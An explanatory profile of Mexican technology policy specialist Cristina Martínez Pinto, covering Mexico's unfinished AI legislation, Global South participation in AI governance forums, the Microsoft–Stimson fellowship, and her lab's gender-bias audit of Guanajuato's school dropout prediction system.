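# Cristina Martínez Pinto on Global South participation in AI governance

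## Who Cristina Martínez Pinto is and who writes the rules for AI

Cristina Martínez Pinto is a Mexican technology policy specialist who founded and runs the PIT Policy Lab, an organisation that works on technology and government in Latin America. PIT stands for public interest technology, which means designing, using and regulating technology so that it serves the public. Much of her work concerns AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. A few governments and companies have most of the influence over those rules, and she has argued for a larger role for Latin America and other regions.

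The usual name for those regions is the Global South, a political label for the countries of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania that international bodies tend to class as developing. These countries vary widely. Mexico, for example, belongs to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. Martínez Pinto also uses the term Global Majority, which covers roughly the same countries and peoples and highlights that they make up most of humanity.

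### Career

Martínez Pinto has a bachelor's degree in international relations from the Tec de Monterrey, a private Mexican university, and a Master in Public Policy from Georgetown University in Washington. She graduated from Georgetown in 2017, according to the *Advisory Board* page of the university's Beeck Center, where she sits on the board. Before starting the PIT Policy Lab, she worked as a digital development consultant at the World Bank, led the AI for Good Lab at the Mexican organisation C Minds, and co-founded IA2030Mx, a national AI coalition. The PIT Policy Lab began as C Minds' first spin-out, and she started it during the pandemic, after the birth of her first child.

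One interview survives from her time at C Minds, in Opinno's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Benefit Everyone in Latin America*, an undated article on a consultancy's website. It describes a joint effort by the Inter-American Development Bank, Mexican governments, universities and non-profit groups to apply AI to local problems such as pupils leaving school early and young people in trouble with the law. Martínez Pinto said C Minds' part was writing policy, designing pilot projects that could grow, and capacity building, which means giving governments and organisations the skills, staff, data and procedures to use and oversee AI themselves. She also spoke about the representation of women, but not of countries. She wanted C Minds to make women's work in AI visible so that women would have "a place at the table", and she wanted more women in leadership as well as in technical jobs.

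The Baker Institute's *Cristina Martínez Pinto* page lists her as a nonresident scholar at its Claudio X. González Center for the U.S. and Mexico, at Rice University in Houston. She has co-written work for the center on AI in the two countries. She has also held a fellowship in responsible AI run by Microsoft and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and wrote an essay for the programme. Responsible AI means building and using AI with attention to fairness, accountability, safety and effects on society. She belongs to two UNESCO networks of experts on AI ethics. In 2023 she won the Equals in Tech Award, which the International Telecommunication Union, UN Women and the mobile operators' association GSMA give jointly. Her lab's best-documented project dealt with school dropout in the Mexican state of Guanajuato.

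### IA2030Mx and the agenda of 2020

Mexico's government presented an AI strategy in 2018, the first in Latin America according to slides that Secihti, the federal science ministry, showed at a forum in 2025. Nine institutions from different sectors founded IA2030Mx, also in 2018. The OECD's *Mexican National AI Agenda* entry describes it as a citizen coalition that wanted an action plan useful to government, universities, civil society and industry. The coalition published that plan, the Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial, in 2020, and the OECD has cited it since.

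It never became government policy. The administration behind the 2018 strategy left office that December, and its successor did not continue the work. In *México Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), an assessment of the country's readiness for AI, UNESCO found that Mexico had no national digital strategy and no national AI strategy, although some state governments had promoted local plans. UNESCO cited a 2023 Latin American index that gave Mexico 2.78 points for vision and institutions, against a regional average of 33.68, and 8.33 for strategy, against 35.41. The economists Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid describe the same weakness as a lack of continuity in digital policy, which contrasts with Mexico's good supply of data.

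The abbreviation ANIA has two meanings in the Mexican documents. Secihti uses it for the 2020 agenda, while UNESCO uses it for the Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, a later group around Senator Alejandra Lagunes. That group asked UNESCO for the assessment in 2023.

It is hard to tell how much of the 2020 agenda came from Martínez Pinto. Her biographies describe her as a co-founder of the coalition but don't attribute any particular part of the text to her, so the agenda is better evidence of what the coalition wanted than of her own views.

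UNESCO was more positive about privacy and access to information, where it judged Mexico's legal framework solid. That judgement rested largely on INAI, the autonomous institute for transparency and data protection. UNESCO also suggested that Mexico could build AI oversight on INAI and the telecommunications regulator, the IFT. Mexico has since abolished both, so the judgement is out of date.

### A law still in preparation

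Legislators had submitted 87 AI initiatives to the federal Congress by the end of 2025, according to Pérez-Llorca's *Artificial Intelligence and Gender Bias* (2026), a law firm's note on an interview. El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026) counted about 200 state-level initiatives in August. Local congresses had approved 39 of them, and only two states had defined AI.

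The most developed federal plan comes from a special Senate commission on AI, which published a working document for a general law in July 2025. As El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026) explains, the plan sorts AI systems by risk:

- It would ban some uses outright, among them cognitive manipulation and social scoring.
- High-risk systems would face reinforced controls.
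- Limited-risk systems would have to meet transparency duties.
- Systems with minimal impact would stay under the ordinary rules for whatever activity they serve.

According to the commission's document, Congress must first amend Articles 3 and 73 of the constitution. The change to Article 73 would give Congress an express power to legislate on AI and to divide responsibilities between the federation and the states. Congress would then have to bring 17 existing laws and regulations into line, by the document's count.

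In February 2026, Senator Karina Isabel Ruiz Ruiz, of the governing party Morena, proposed a bill that, unlike the commission's plan, does not start with a constitutional reform. It would create a national AI agency with the power to classify systems, and would allow fines in proportion to the harm done and the profit made. In August, however, Gabriela Jiménez, a deputy leader of Morena in the lower house, filed a proposal to amend Article 73, according to Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026). The constitutional route therefore had support in both chambers, but Congress had not completed either approach.

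The commission said in April 2026 that it was ready to file its bill, but the session closed that month without a bill reaching the floor. In October the commission was still drafting. On November 18, López-Portillo (2026) wrote in *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?* that Congress wanted a law before the end of the year, and warned that a rushed law could do as much damage as having none. Six days later, the Mexican Academy of Communication reported that it had made 58 proposals on a Senate bill. It had also joined talks on another initiative, which the deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez were preparing (Quadratín, *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA*, 2026).

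The timetable slipped again on December 3, when President Claudia Sheinbaum announced public forums on AI regulation for 2027. El Imparcial's *Sheinbaum anuncia foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México durante 2027* (2026) reported that specialists, legislators and representatives of various sectors would take part. Zócalo's *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026) treated the news as a postponement, since Sheinbaum had already spoken of the need for rules during 2026. Congress could act before the forums end, but that now looks unlikely.

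Meanwhile, Mexico regulates AI piece by piece. El Economista lists federal rules on cloning performers' voices and images and on the algorithms that manage work on digital platforms. Mexican companies that sell AI services in Europe must also follow European rules.

### How the EU, the United States and China shape rules elsewhere

That last duty is an example of the European Union's influence. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU, so a Mexican firm with European customers has to comply whatever Mexico's Congress does. Other legislatures also borrow from EU law, a pattern that the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. The Mexican Senate commission's plan looks like a current example, because its four levels of risk closely match those of the AI Act, which also bans social scoring and harmful manipulation.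 Borrowing is practical for a country with few specialists of its own, but Europeans chose the categories with European institutions in mind, and a ministry or regulator with less money and staff may not be able to enforce rules based on them.

American influence depends less on legislation, because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law for others to copy. It comes from companies whose products are used around the world and from Washington's control over exports of advanced chips. Since July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on the subject, the US government has also promoted exports of complete American AI packages, from hardware to models and applications. American companies also speak directly to foreign lawmakers. In October 2026 the chair of the Mexican Senate's AI commission, Rolando Zapata Bello, opened a discussion called "MeetUp Claude", named after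 the American company Anthropic's AI system. Hoy Tamaulipas' *Senado busca regular inteligencia artificial ante riesgos para empleos y privacidad* (2026) reports that Claude's representative in Mexico told the meeting that rules from countries such as the United States and Japan would not necessarily suit Mexican needs. The advice may well be sound, but it came from a supplier that the future law would regulate. Zapata Bello said the commission was taking contributions from specialists, companies and academics into account in its draft.

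China works more through infrastructure and diplomacy. Chinese companies build telecommunications networks and data centres in many developing countries, and Chinese laboratories release capable models that anyone can download and adapt. China also sponsored a resolution on capacity building in AI that the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. China's approach appeals to governments that want equipment and training without many conditions, but it risks replacing their dependence on one foreign supplier with dependence on another.

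### Forums open to other countries

A country that cannot influence markets on its own can still try to influence rules through multilateral forums, which are bodies or meetings where many states negotiate or consult. Three of these matter most for AI, and none can make binding law.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. New Delhi, which hosted in February 2026, was the first host city in the Global South. The summits bring together heads of government, companies and researchers, and usually end in a declaration or voluntary commitments. The host largely decides the theme and the guest list, so a country's chance to take part varies from one summit to the next. Brazil and Chile were the only Latin American countries to sign the Bletchley declaration. Governments can also easily decline to sign, as the United States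 and Britain did with the Paris text in 2025.

UNESCO has a steadier membership. Its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 countries adopted in 2021, is based on human rights and dignity and sets out principles such as transparency and privacy, along with policy steps for governments. To help states carry it out, UNESCO designed the readiness assessment that Mexico completed. The assessment there drew on 18 discussion groups and more than 250 people and organisations, including legislators, officials, academics, companies and civil society. The resulting advice was to map the country's AI sector, put the legal framework in order, design institutions and issue a national strategy. Mexico's record since then illustrates the weakness of this method, which is that UNESCO can assess and advise governments but cannot make them act. It has even less influence over the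 leading AI companies, and in July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave the organisation at the end of 2026.

The newest of the three is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with an independent scientific panel of 40 experts that assesses evidence about AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Every UN member state may take part, which no AI summit guarantees, and companies, researchers and civil society groups are also included. But to have equal influence, a delegation needs people who understand the technology and know what their country wants from it, and a government without an AI strategy will find it harder to send people who know what it wants.

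### The evidence for her views

Few of Martínez Pinto's statements on international AI governance are documented. Interviews and essays under her name alone are the best guide to her opinions, provided the date is clear. In the Opinno interview, for instance, she describes her work at C Minds, but the interview is not evidence of what she thinks of the UN Global Dialogue. A co-authored paper shows which conclusions she was willing to sign, but seldom who contributed which argument. PIT Policy Lab publications show what the organisation did and recommended under her direction, though other people there may have written them.

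Institutional biographies agree on her posts and degrees and are reliable for those, but they are weaker evidence of her influence. The Stimson Center's text, ITU's *Cristina Martinez Pinto* and the World Bank's *Cristina Martinez Pinto, Founder of the PIT Policy Lab* share whole phrases, so they probably draw on a text that she or her lab supplied, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. Other writers' arguments about the Global South can help to test her position, but they should not be attributed to her where she hasn't made them herself, even if she would probably agree.

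## The Stimson and Microsoft fellowship and the case for Global South voices

Martínez Pinto wrote an essay for the Global Perspectives: Responsible AI Fellowship, one of her few texts on AI without a co-author. Microsoft and the Stimson Center set up the programme in 2023 to bring more people from developing countries into discussions of AI policy, and she was in the first group of fellows.

### How the fellowship works

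Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI pays for the programme, and Stimson's Strategic Foresight Hub runs it. The Stimson Center also names two Microsoft employees as "implementation partners", and both sit on one of the think tank's councils. Fellows receive a stipend and meet online for structured discussions about the benefits and harms of AI in developing countries. Stimson then publishes summaries of the discussions, along with videos in which the fellows present their ideas. The Stimson Center's *RAI Session* summarises the fifth and last session for the second group of fellows, held in April 2025. Four fellows presented case studies and research on using AI for community problems, and the group discussed them.

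The first fellows came from 14 countries, after what Microsoft (2024) called a "comprehensive global search". Three of the countries were Latin American (Mexico, Chile and the Dominican Republic), and the others included Nigeria, India, Kyrgyzstan and Serbia. The organisers chose the fellows, so they spoke as individual experts and not as delegates of their countries.

Microsoft says that in 2023 the fellows informed its approach to the AI Blueprint for India, a paper with the company's ideas on how India should govern AI, and helped it present case studies of responsible AI. The company does not say which fellows contributed or what changed in the Blueprint because of them. Any influence they had was on an American company's recommendations to the Indian government.

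Microsoft also has a commercial reason to listen. In *The power of context*, a 2025 company post, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, argues that AI's benefits will not spread if people distrust the technology, and that products designed around the Global North will not be widely adopted elsewhere. She wants the fellows' knowledge to inform how the company builds and distributes its technology. That is a sensible reason to run such a programme, but she doesn't name a product or policy that a fellow changed.

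### An essay for business schools

In her essay "Training the next generation of Responsible AI Entrepreneurs", Martínez Pinto argues that MBA programmes can set new standards for business by teaching future founders to respect human dignity and consider the risks their companies create. She addresses business school deans and people who want to start AI companies, and she does not discuss treaties, regulators or negotiations between states.

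She begins with figures from a study of Latin American AI start-ups, which she doesn't name. The number of start-ups doubled between 2018 and 2020. They made up a market of about $4.2 billion and employed an estimated 38,000 people, and the median age of their founders was 29. In the same study, men founded 92% of the companies, and women made up only 15% of the employees, or about 5,700 people. The data end in 2020, before ChatGPT and the wave of companies that followed it, so they describe a smaller industry than today's.

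She makes five recommendations:

1. Courses should go beyond profit and efficiency and cover accountability, liability and social impact. Schools can start from UNESCO's Recommendation and from existing teaching materials, including a booklet by C Minds and Meta.
2. Schools should value leadership skills as much as technical ones and give social scientists and the humanities a larger part. Her example is an executive degree in the humanities from the Virginia Tech Institute for Leadership in Technology.
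3. They should bring in more women through incentives, mentoring and diversity programmes.
4. They should work with policy schools to prepare founders for GovTech, the business of solving governments' digital problems.
5. Teachers should experiment with large language models, carefully and critically, using guides from UNESCO and OpenAI. Deans at a Latin American conference had asked her how to deal with these tools.

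She has ties to two of the institutions she recommends. She used to work at C Minds, according to the note under the essay. The Baker Institute also lists her among the first fellows of the Virginia Tech institute, which isn't mentioned in the note. Her figure for the GovTech market, "more than $400,000,000", is probably a slip, since the usual estimates for the world market are in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

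The third recommendation follows most directly from her evidence, but an MBA is expensive and comes late in a career. It can help a woman who already has a degree and can afford further study, though it does little about whatever kept other women out of technical jobs years earlier.

Martínez Pinto ends the essay with a slogan, the "Minimum Virtuous Product". She writes that it is replacing the "minimum viable product", the simplest version of an idea, which start-ups often launch to see whether customers want it. She adds that Silicon Valley's culture of moving fast and breaking things "has long been over". The venture capitalist Hemant Taneja had used the same phrase in *Harvard Business Review* in 2019, for products whose makers check the effects on everyone concerned and build in protection against harm. The slogan is a clear enough standard for founders, but her account is hard to accept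 as a description of the industry in January 2024, when the largest AI companies were racing to release new models.

Her last sentence is the only one about global representation. In it, she presents the fellowship as part of a wave of initiatives that put "the spotlight on Global Majority practitioners", who challenge the status quo and start debates from new angles. She gives no example of such a debate, or of one that changed a decision. She credits the programme with giving practitioners visibility, which is less than a share in decisions, and the programme itself published her text.

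Still, the essay implies that the people who build products should have the first say in shaping AI, so it matters who they are and what their teachers taught them. This view has some merit in a country like Mexico, where Congress has been preparing a general AI law since 2025 and a business school can change its courses within a year. But most Latin American founders build on models that companies elsewhere have trained. Jean García Periche, the Dominican fellow, complains in the same series that the region mainly imports AI. A well-trained founder can decide whether and how to use a foreign model, but has no influence over its training data or its owner's terms of sale. Better entrepreneurs would therefore give the region more control over applications than over the underlying technology.

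### Two podcasts and an article in Spanish

In episode 16 of the podcast Let's Talk AI, Martínez Pinto and the host, Thomas Bustos, discussed public interest technology, global AI governance and the European Union's approach. The episode's page has no date, but the episode probably came out before August 30, 2024, when the podcast published episode 75. The written description lists topics but doesn't report her opinions. It mentions "her quest to shape global AI governance", but that is the show's wording, and the description names a different university for her master's degree than her other biographies do.

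An earlier interview, on the podcast *Forum:GovTech Europe* in February 2021, covered start-ups in Latin America, the Biden administration's plans for technology policy and the regulation of emerging technologies. Its description doesn't include her opinions either. She has no documented statement, in English or Spanish, on how the United States, the EU or China influences other countries' AI rules. Her essay recommends "risk-based approaches" to founders, and the EU's AI Act also sorts systems by risk, but many other bodies use the idea, so the recommendation isn't enough to show that she supports the European model.

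In *Diversidad, equidad e inclusión en la práctica*, an article for the *Social Innovations Journal*, Martínez Pinto is more explicit about who takes part in AI projects. She writes about her lab's work "from the perspective of the Global South". One project dealt with crowd workers, who do small online jobs such as labelling images, transcribing audio and moderating content. AI companies need this labour to train their systems, and many of the Latin Americans who do it are women.

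The PIT Policy Lab and three partners interviewed more than 60 of these women. Three quarters did the work on top of caring for their families, and more than half had to negotiate their duties at home to find time for it. Most wanted to learn from more experienced workers. The partners built a platform to connect the women with each other, and tools to help them present themselves and deal with clients. They also recommended that the companies running the work platforms audit pay, publish how they set it and create effective complaint procedures.

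Martínez Pinto writes that a community is a first step towards self-organisation and representation for these workers. That goes further than her fellowship essay, because workers who organise can bargain without waiting for an invitation. But the platforms were free to ignore the recommendations, and the article doesn't say whether any platform followed one.

A second project produced what she describes as the first paper in Spanish on AI and Indigenous peoples in Latin America and the Caribbean, which her lab drafted with UNESCO between 2021 and 2023. In her account, outside developers run most AI projects that concern Indigenous communities, without understanding the communities' priorities and usually without involving their leaders. The paper argues that the communities should help write ethical frameworks for AI and lead its development. This is the clearest criticism of exclusion under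 her name, although it concerns who runs projects inside a country more than which countries make the rules. The paper also shows how hard its advice is to follow, since by her description it was based on an extensive literature review, which is not the same as having Indigenous leaders help write it.

She ends the article by writing that organisations in the Global South led by women or under-represented groups struggle to find funding once the initial grant has run out.

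### Advising through UNESCO

Martínez Pinto's documented role in multilateral forums is advisory and mostly at UNESCO. She belongs to two UNESCO networks, Women4Ethical AI and AI Ethics Experts without Borders, though the Baker Institute's biography doesn't list when she joined or what she has done in them. UNESCO launched Women4Ethical AI in April 2023 with 17 women from academia, civil society, business and regulation. According to the trade publication AIwire (2023), the network is meant to help governments and companies apply the gender provisions of UNESCO's Recommendation.

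On request, the other network advises governments that are carrying out the Recommendation. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* lists the experts' main tools as the readiness assessment, which Mexico has completed, and an ethical impact assessment.

In February 2026 UNESCO published a report on the first of those tools, *Context Matters: Localising UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology*. Martínez Pinto wrote it with three others, one of whom lists it on a personal *News & Updates* page. The report bears on the larger question of who writes the rules, because UNESCO designed a single method for countries with very different institutions. The same co-author's work in Panama a month later shows some of what local adaptation can involve. The team there held four consultations, some outside the capital, with more than 100 participants.

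This is probably the closest she has come to influencing an international instrument. A change to the method could affect the advice many governments receive, although four people wrote the report and UNESCO decides what to do with it.

There is little evidence of other roles. ITU has a profile of her on its website, but it mentions no talk or event. The Baker Institute's biography does not mention any role in the AI summits or the UN Global Dialogue.

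### The regional position of July 2026

Other Latin American organisations addressed the Global Dialogue directly. Before the Dialogue's first meeting in Geneva, 30 civil society groups and universities contributed to a common position through a survey, a webinar and a meeting at a regional ministerial summit on AI ethics. The international ethics organisation Globethics coordinated the work and published the result as *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026).

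The PIT Policy Lab is not among the 18 organisations that endorsed the final text, and Martínez Pinto is not among the 11 individuals who signed it. The Spanish version from Globethics lists the same names. Her absence doesn't show that she disagreed. The consultation took place only weeks before the Geneva meeting, so she may have missed a short deadline, or she may not have been invited. She and the coordinator, Paola Galvez Callirgos, both belong to Women4Ethical AI.

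The signatories describe Latin America and the Caribbean as a region that has always been on the edge of the forums where others set the rules of the digital economy. It receives 1.12% of global AI investment, according to a regional index they cite, while supplying cheap labour for data labelling and, increasingly, land and water for data centres. They want binding international rules with regular reporting by states, and they urge governments to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is open to countries outside Europe. They would ban seven kinds of system, including lethal autonomous weapons, mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. They also want international aid to fund regional computing power, independent auditors and training that keeps specialists in the region, and they want companies that develop the most advanced models to help pay to digitise and preserve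 Indigenous and creole languages.

The signatories say representation in technical standards bodies such as ISO is hindered by long, complex processes that require delegates to attend repeatedly, and by documents that are nearly all in English. They ask for public money to keep Latin Americans involved, as well as help with languages. In AI governance generally, they want participation by civil society and universities to be a "binding procedural condition", with independent funding, access to information, protection against reprisals and the power to request an audit when a system poses serious risks.

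Some of this is close to Martínez Pinto's work. The signatories want UNESCO's readiness assessment to serve as the region's common diagnostic tool, and she has co-written a report on adapting it. Their concern for women and Indigenous peoples also appears in her article. But in her essay she tries to persuade business schools and founders, while the signatories want legal duties and prohibitions. She has not said publicly whether she would support those.

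### Presence and power

The fellowship can usefully be judged against the signatories' conditions for participation. Microsoft pays for it, so the funding is not independent. Fellows can publish, but they have no right to see the company's internal information or demand an audit. A critic could fairly say that the programme lets them join the debate but gives them no power over its outcome.

Control over the agenda is part of the problem. Derechos Digitales (2025), a Latin American digital rights organisation, says that debates on AI rules move quickly, follow agendas and timetables that are not always clear, and have generally not adequately included Latin American countries or civil society. People who join after others have set the agenda can comment on it but will find it hard to change.

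For example, several fellows attended the Paris summit of February 2025. Crampton writes that Microsoft recorded conversations there about what it would take for people in their regions to adopt AI widely. Some speakers raised pitfalls, but the premise was that wide adoption is the goal. That premise suits a company that sells AI, whereas a government might have preferred to discuss prices, ownership of data or whether to buy AI at all. Crampton's post profiles four fellows, but not Martínez Pinto.

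India's summit a year later changed the balance somewhat, because a Global South government could now influence the themes and guest list as host. That helped India more than it helped countries that only attended. Southern researchers have also begun to organise among themselves. The speakers in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* included Kenya's technology envoy, an official with a leading role in the Indian summit, the heads of Indian and African research groups, and Crampton. Such a network can choose its research questions more freely than a fellow in a company's programme can, but large firms and foundations have evidently been close to it from the start.

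Supporters of the fellowship can reply that a company learns from the fellows what it would otherwise get wrong. Aziz Soltobaev, the fellow from Kyrgyzstan, told Microsoft that the Global North had expected people in developing countries to need computer skills, but many of them went online mainly by phone. A company that takes this seriously will design different products, even without a vote on the matter.

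The programme has also published criticism. In the series Microsoft hosts, the Nigerian lawyer Akintunde Agunbiade wrote that his country's intelligence agencies buy surveillance technology that largely escapes oversight, and that a country importing AI may also import the supplier's values. Another essay argued that AI ethics should add to human rights law, not override it. These are serious objections, and García Periche's complaint about dependence on imports is awkward for an exporter to print. Microsoft attaches a notice to each essay saying the views are the fellow's alone. This protects the writer's independence, but it also lets the company publish objections without acting on them.

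The contacts matter as well. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship* supports civil society experts from the Global South seeking to join the UN Global Dialogue. Like Microsoft's programme, it offers them access, experience and connections. Foundation money also has conditions. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party, directs its fellows towards issues that matter to the green movement. If they refused every sponsor with an interest, many smaller organisations couldn't attend, and Martínez Pinto's remark about funding suggests she knows this from experience. Scarce funding could also make a grant holder slower to criticise the donor, though nothing shows that it has affected what she writes.

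It is hard to say what the fellowship did for her in particular, because she already had a career in technology policy and her later posts may owe little to it. If power means being able to change a decision, her advisory work at UNESCO looks more promising than the fellowship. Governments use the readiness assessment to plan their policies, while Microsoft has yet to name a decision of its own that a fellow changed.

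## Building local capacity: the school dropout project in Guanajuato

In 2022 the education ministry of Guanajuato, a state of more than six million people in central Mexico, was building software to predict which pupils would drop out. The PIT Policy Lab and three partners tested the software for bias against girls, trained the ministry's staff and wrote guidance for other officials.

### The dropout problem and SATPE

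In November 2022, the Secretaría de Educación de Guanajuato, the state's education ministry, reported that about 40,000 students leave education in the state every year. The figure appears in *Educational Trajectories*, the ministry's entry in OECD OPSI's collection of public-sector innovations. The ministry's later *Política Integral de Permanencia y Recuperación* put the ten-year average at more than 64,000 across all levels, and the figure for the pandemic at 85,000. Lower secondary schools, for children aged about 12 to 14, lose more than 15,000 pupils a year, or close to 4%. Boys, pupils with low marks and those from the poorest families are especially likely to leave. The ministry links girls' departures to pregnancy, early unions and care work at home, and boys' departures to informal jobs that help support the family.

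Dropout increases as students get older. Of every 100 children who started primary school in Guanajuato in 2010, 83 began the third year of lower secondary and 48 began the last year of upper secondary, according to *Desafiliación escolar VS Permanencia*, Tecnológico de Monterrey's evaluation for the state government. The national figures were 86 and 52.

The ministry designed SATPE, the Early Action System for School Permanence, to identify lower secondary pupils at risk of dropping out. Some of the partners' texts wrongly say "higher education". The work began in 2021 with combining the state's scattered databases. The Secretaría de Educación de Guanajuato's *Proyectos insumo para el desarrollo del Sistema de Alerta Temprana* (2022) lists school records, staffing, payroll and the condition of school buildings among the data to combine. Antena Labs, a private company, helped combine the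 data and developed the first predictive model, while the World Bank gave technical help with building and evaluating the model.

Ricaurte and Nájera (2024), in *SATPE*, a study for Derechos Digitales, describe how the system works:

1. It draws on pupils' school records, the state's catalogue of schools, a survey of learning and information about teachers.
2. A machine learning method called XGBoost looks for patterns in past data. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones.
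3. The model uses 16 variables to give each pupil a percentage risk of dropping out, which the system turns into red, yellow or green.
4. Schools receive a list of the pupils most at risk, along with an "action framework" that suggests what head teachers, teachers and families can do.

The fourth step matters most to pupils, because an alert alone does not keep them in school. It was also the least developed in 2022, when the ministry still expected to add care protocols and programmes for parents in a second phase. In 2022–23, 671 of the state's 1,342 public lower secondary schools took part, some as a control group. All of them took part the following year.

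### The consortium's work

USAID, then the US government's main foreign aid agency, funded the project through the Equitable AI Challenge, a competition on gender bias. Digital Frontiers' *Introducing Winners of USAID's Equitable AI Challenge* dates the competition's launch to autumn 2021, but Martínez Pinto says early 2022 in *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Practice*, the English version of her journal article. She writes that the organisers invited 28 semifinalists to an event to develop their ideas together. There the PIT Policy Lab formed a consortium with three consultancies, Itad, Athena Infonomics and Women in Digital Transformation. Their proposal was one of five to win a grant.

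The project ran from September 2022 to April 2023, according to Itad's *USAID's Equitable AI Challenge* (2022). The ministry had begun training its algorithm only in the second half of 2022, so its builders could still change the system fairly easily when the partners examined it.

They held workshops on gender, human rights and technology. Itad's *Mitigating AI gender bias in an international development context* (2023) explains that the ministry had until then concentrated on privacy and the protection of personal data. But a system that keeps every record confidential can still overlook one group of children more often than another. Martínez Pinto writes that the ministry's technical team also learned to use the bias-testing software so it could check other models later.

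The partners also wrote two documents for officials elsewhere. USAID's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics Guide* (2023) introduces local policymakers to AI and its risks, uses education as the main example, and includes questions to consider. USAID's *Checklist for AI Deployment* (2023) is more practical. It takes a team through six phases, from the legal basis to what the system should do, and turns yes-or-no answers into scores.

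The scoring is generous. One item on transparency and accountability has two questions, on whether the people affected can get a clear description of the system and whether it's clear who is responsible for errors, for instance through a complaints procedure. A team gets the point if it answers yes to at least half the questions, so a system with nobody responsible for its mistakes could still earn full marks on accountability. The checklist is useful to a team that wants to do well, but because teams score themselves, it offers little protection against a team that doesn't.

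In Martínez Pinto's summary, the consortium also recommended that governments consult the people an AI system will affect, set ethical criteria for data work, measure results and keep humans involved in decisions.

Martínez Pinto's published account of the project is clearly her own work, but her part in the project itself is hard to separate from her organisation's. She describes the three projects in her article as led by the PIT Policy Lab, while Athena Infonomics called this consortium "Itad-led". Ricaurte and Nájera credit the lab with coordinating the recommendations. Martínez Pinto attributes the bias test to "the team", and the partners don't report that she ran it or wrote either document.

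### How the bias test works

The team used AI Fairness 360, a free, open-source toolkit from IBM. It measures how much a model's treatment of two groups differs and offers ways to reduce the difference by adjusting the training data, the training process or the model's outputs.

To illustrate the basic calculation, suppose that 100 girls and 100 boys later drop out, and testers check which of them the system had flagged.

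| Invented figures | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Later dropped out | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged as at risk | 70 | 74 |
| Missed | 30 | 26 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 26% |

The gap in miss rates is four percentage points (30% minus 26%). Testers can calculate it only for pupils whose outcomes they know, so they normally run the model on data from a past school year.

One way to close the gap is to lower the score at which a girl gets an alert until the system catches 74 of the 100. This adds four girls to the list but still misses 26. The lower threshold will also flag some girls who would have stayed in school anyway, which takes up teachers' time. Missing four more boys would also close the gap, but it would help nobody. Even a system that missed 90 girls and 90 boys would pass this test, so testers need to look at overall accuracy too.

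Whether a system appears biased can depend on the measure used. Some tests compare the share of all girls flagged with the share of all boys flagged. In Guanajuato, boys drop out more often, so an accurate system should flag more boys, and such a test could show bias against girls where there is none.

### The 4% result

The project's one published measurement is 4%, which the partners describe differently. Martínez Pinto writes that the team found and mitigated "a 4% gender bias" that misclassified girls as not at risk. Athena Infonomics' *Equitable AI in Education* says the bias could have led the system to misidentify up to 4% of at-risk girls. Itad's *USAID's Equitable Challenge project wins EQUALS in Tech Award* (2023) also says "up to", and adds that four out of 100 girls would have missed the help they needed. The heading in Itad's *Promoting more equitable and ethical AI use* (May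 2024) is "We prevented 4% of at-risk girls from being missed".

Read literally, some of these sentences mean that the system missed only four of every 100 girls who were going to drop out, which would be a surprisingly good result for a prototype. The 4% was more likely a gap between girls and boys, as in the invented example, or the extra share of girls missed because of the bias. This is a guess, because the partners' accounts don't give the miss rate for boys, the measure used or the model's accuracy after the correction.

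If the 4% figure holds for the whole state, it would affect fewer than 300 girls a year, since lower secondary schools lose about 15,000 pupils a year and probably fewer than half are girls. The problem is still worth fixing, especially as doing so costs little. But an alert doesn't guarantee help, and none of the partners reports how many of these girls received support or stayed in school. Itad's claim that 4% more girls are getting the support they need therefore goes beyond the published evidence.

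In December 2023, the project won the Equals in Tech Award for research, selected from more than 132 nominations. Martínez Pinto's biographies list this award, which the whole consortium shared.

### The Derechos Digitales study

Ricaurte and Nájera studied SATPE as a public policy. They read official documents, press reports and technical reports, sent freedom of information requests to the government, and interviewed three people from the public and private sectors who had helped develop or run the system. They interviewed nobody outside the project, so their study can't show what it was like for a pupil or parent to learn that the system had marked a child red.

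Ricaurte and Nájera found that the ministry had written no new privacy notice for SATPE and relied on an existing one, which lets it use pupils' data to build databases and for operational and statistical purposes. Families had consented to that notice, in many cases only tacitly. Ricaurte and Nájera accept that this gave the ministry a legal basis, but they describe the rights to see, correct, delete or object to the use of personal data as an afterthought in SATPE.

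Responsibility was also spread thinly across ten organisations, not counting the schools. The state told the researchers that it had signed no legal agreement with the World Bank because the bank gave only technical assistance. But according to the ministry's own policy document, the bank financed the project from the start.

They found that SATPE "has not contributed to reducing school dropout", though officials thought it had made school managers more aware of the problem. They give no figures for this, and most of their evidence came from the system's first two years. The ministry lists the results of a World Bank evaluation among its achievements for 2023 but doesn't say what those results were.

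The study also reports criticism that the state's wider education programme left poverty, family violence and mental health off its list of causes. The ministry has since named economic problems as one of the two main reasons for dropping out. A model based mostly on school records can detect such problems only after they have begun to affect a child's schooling.

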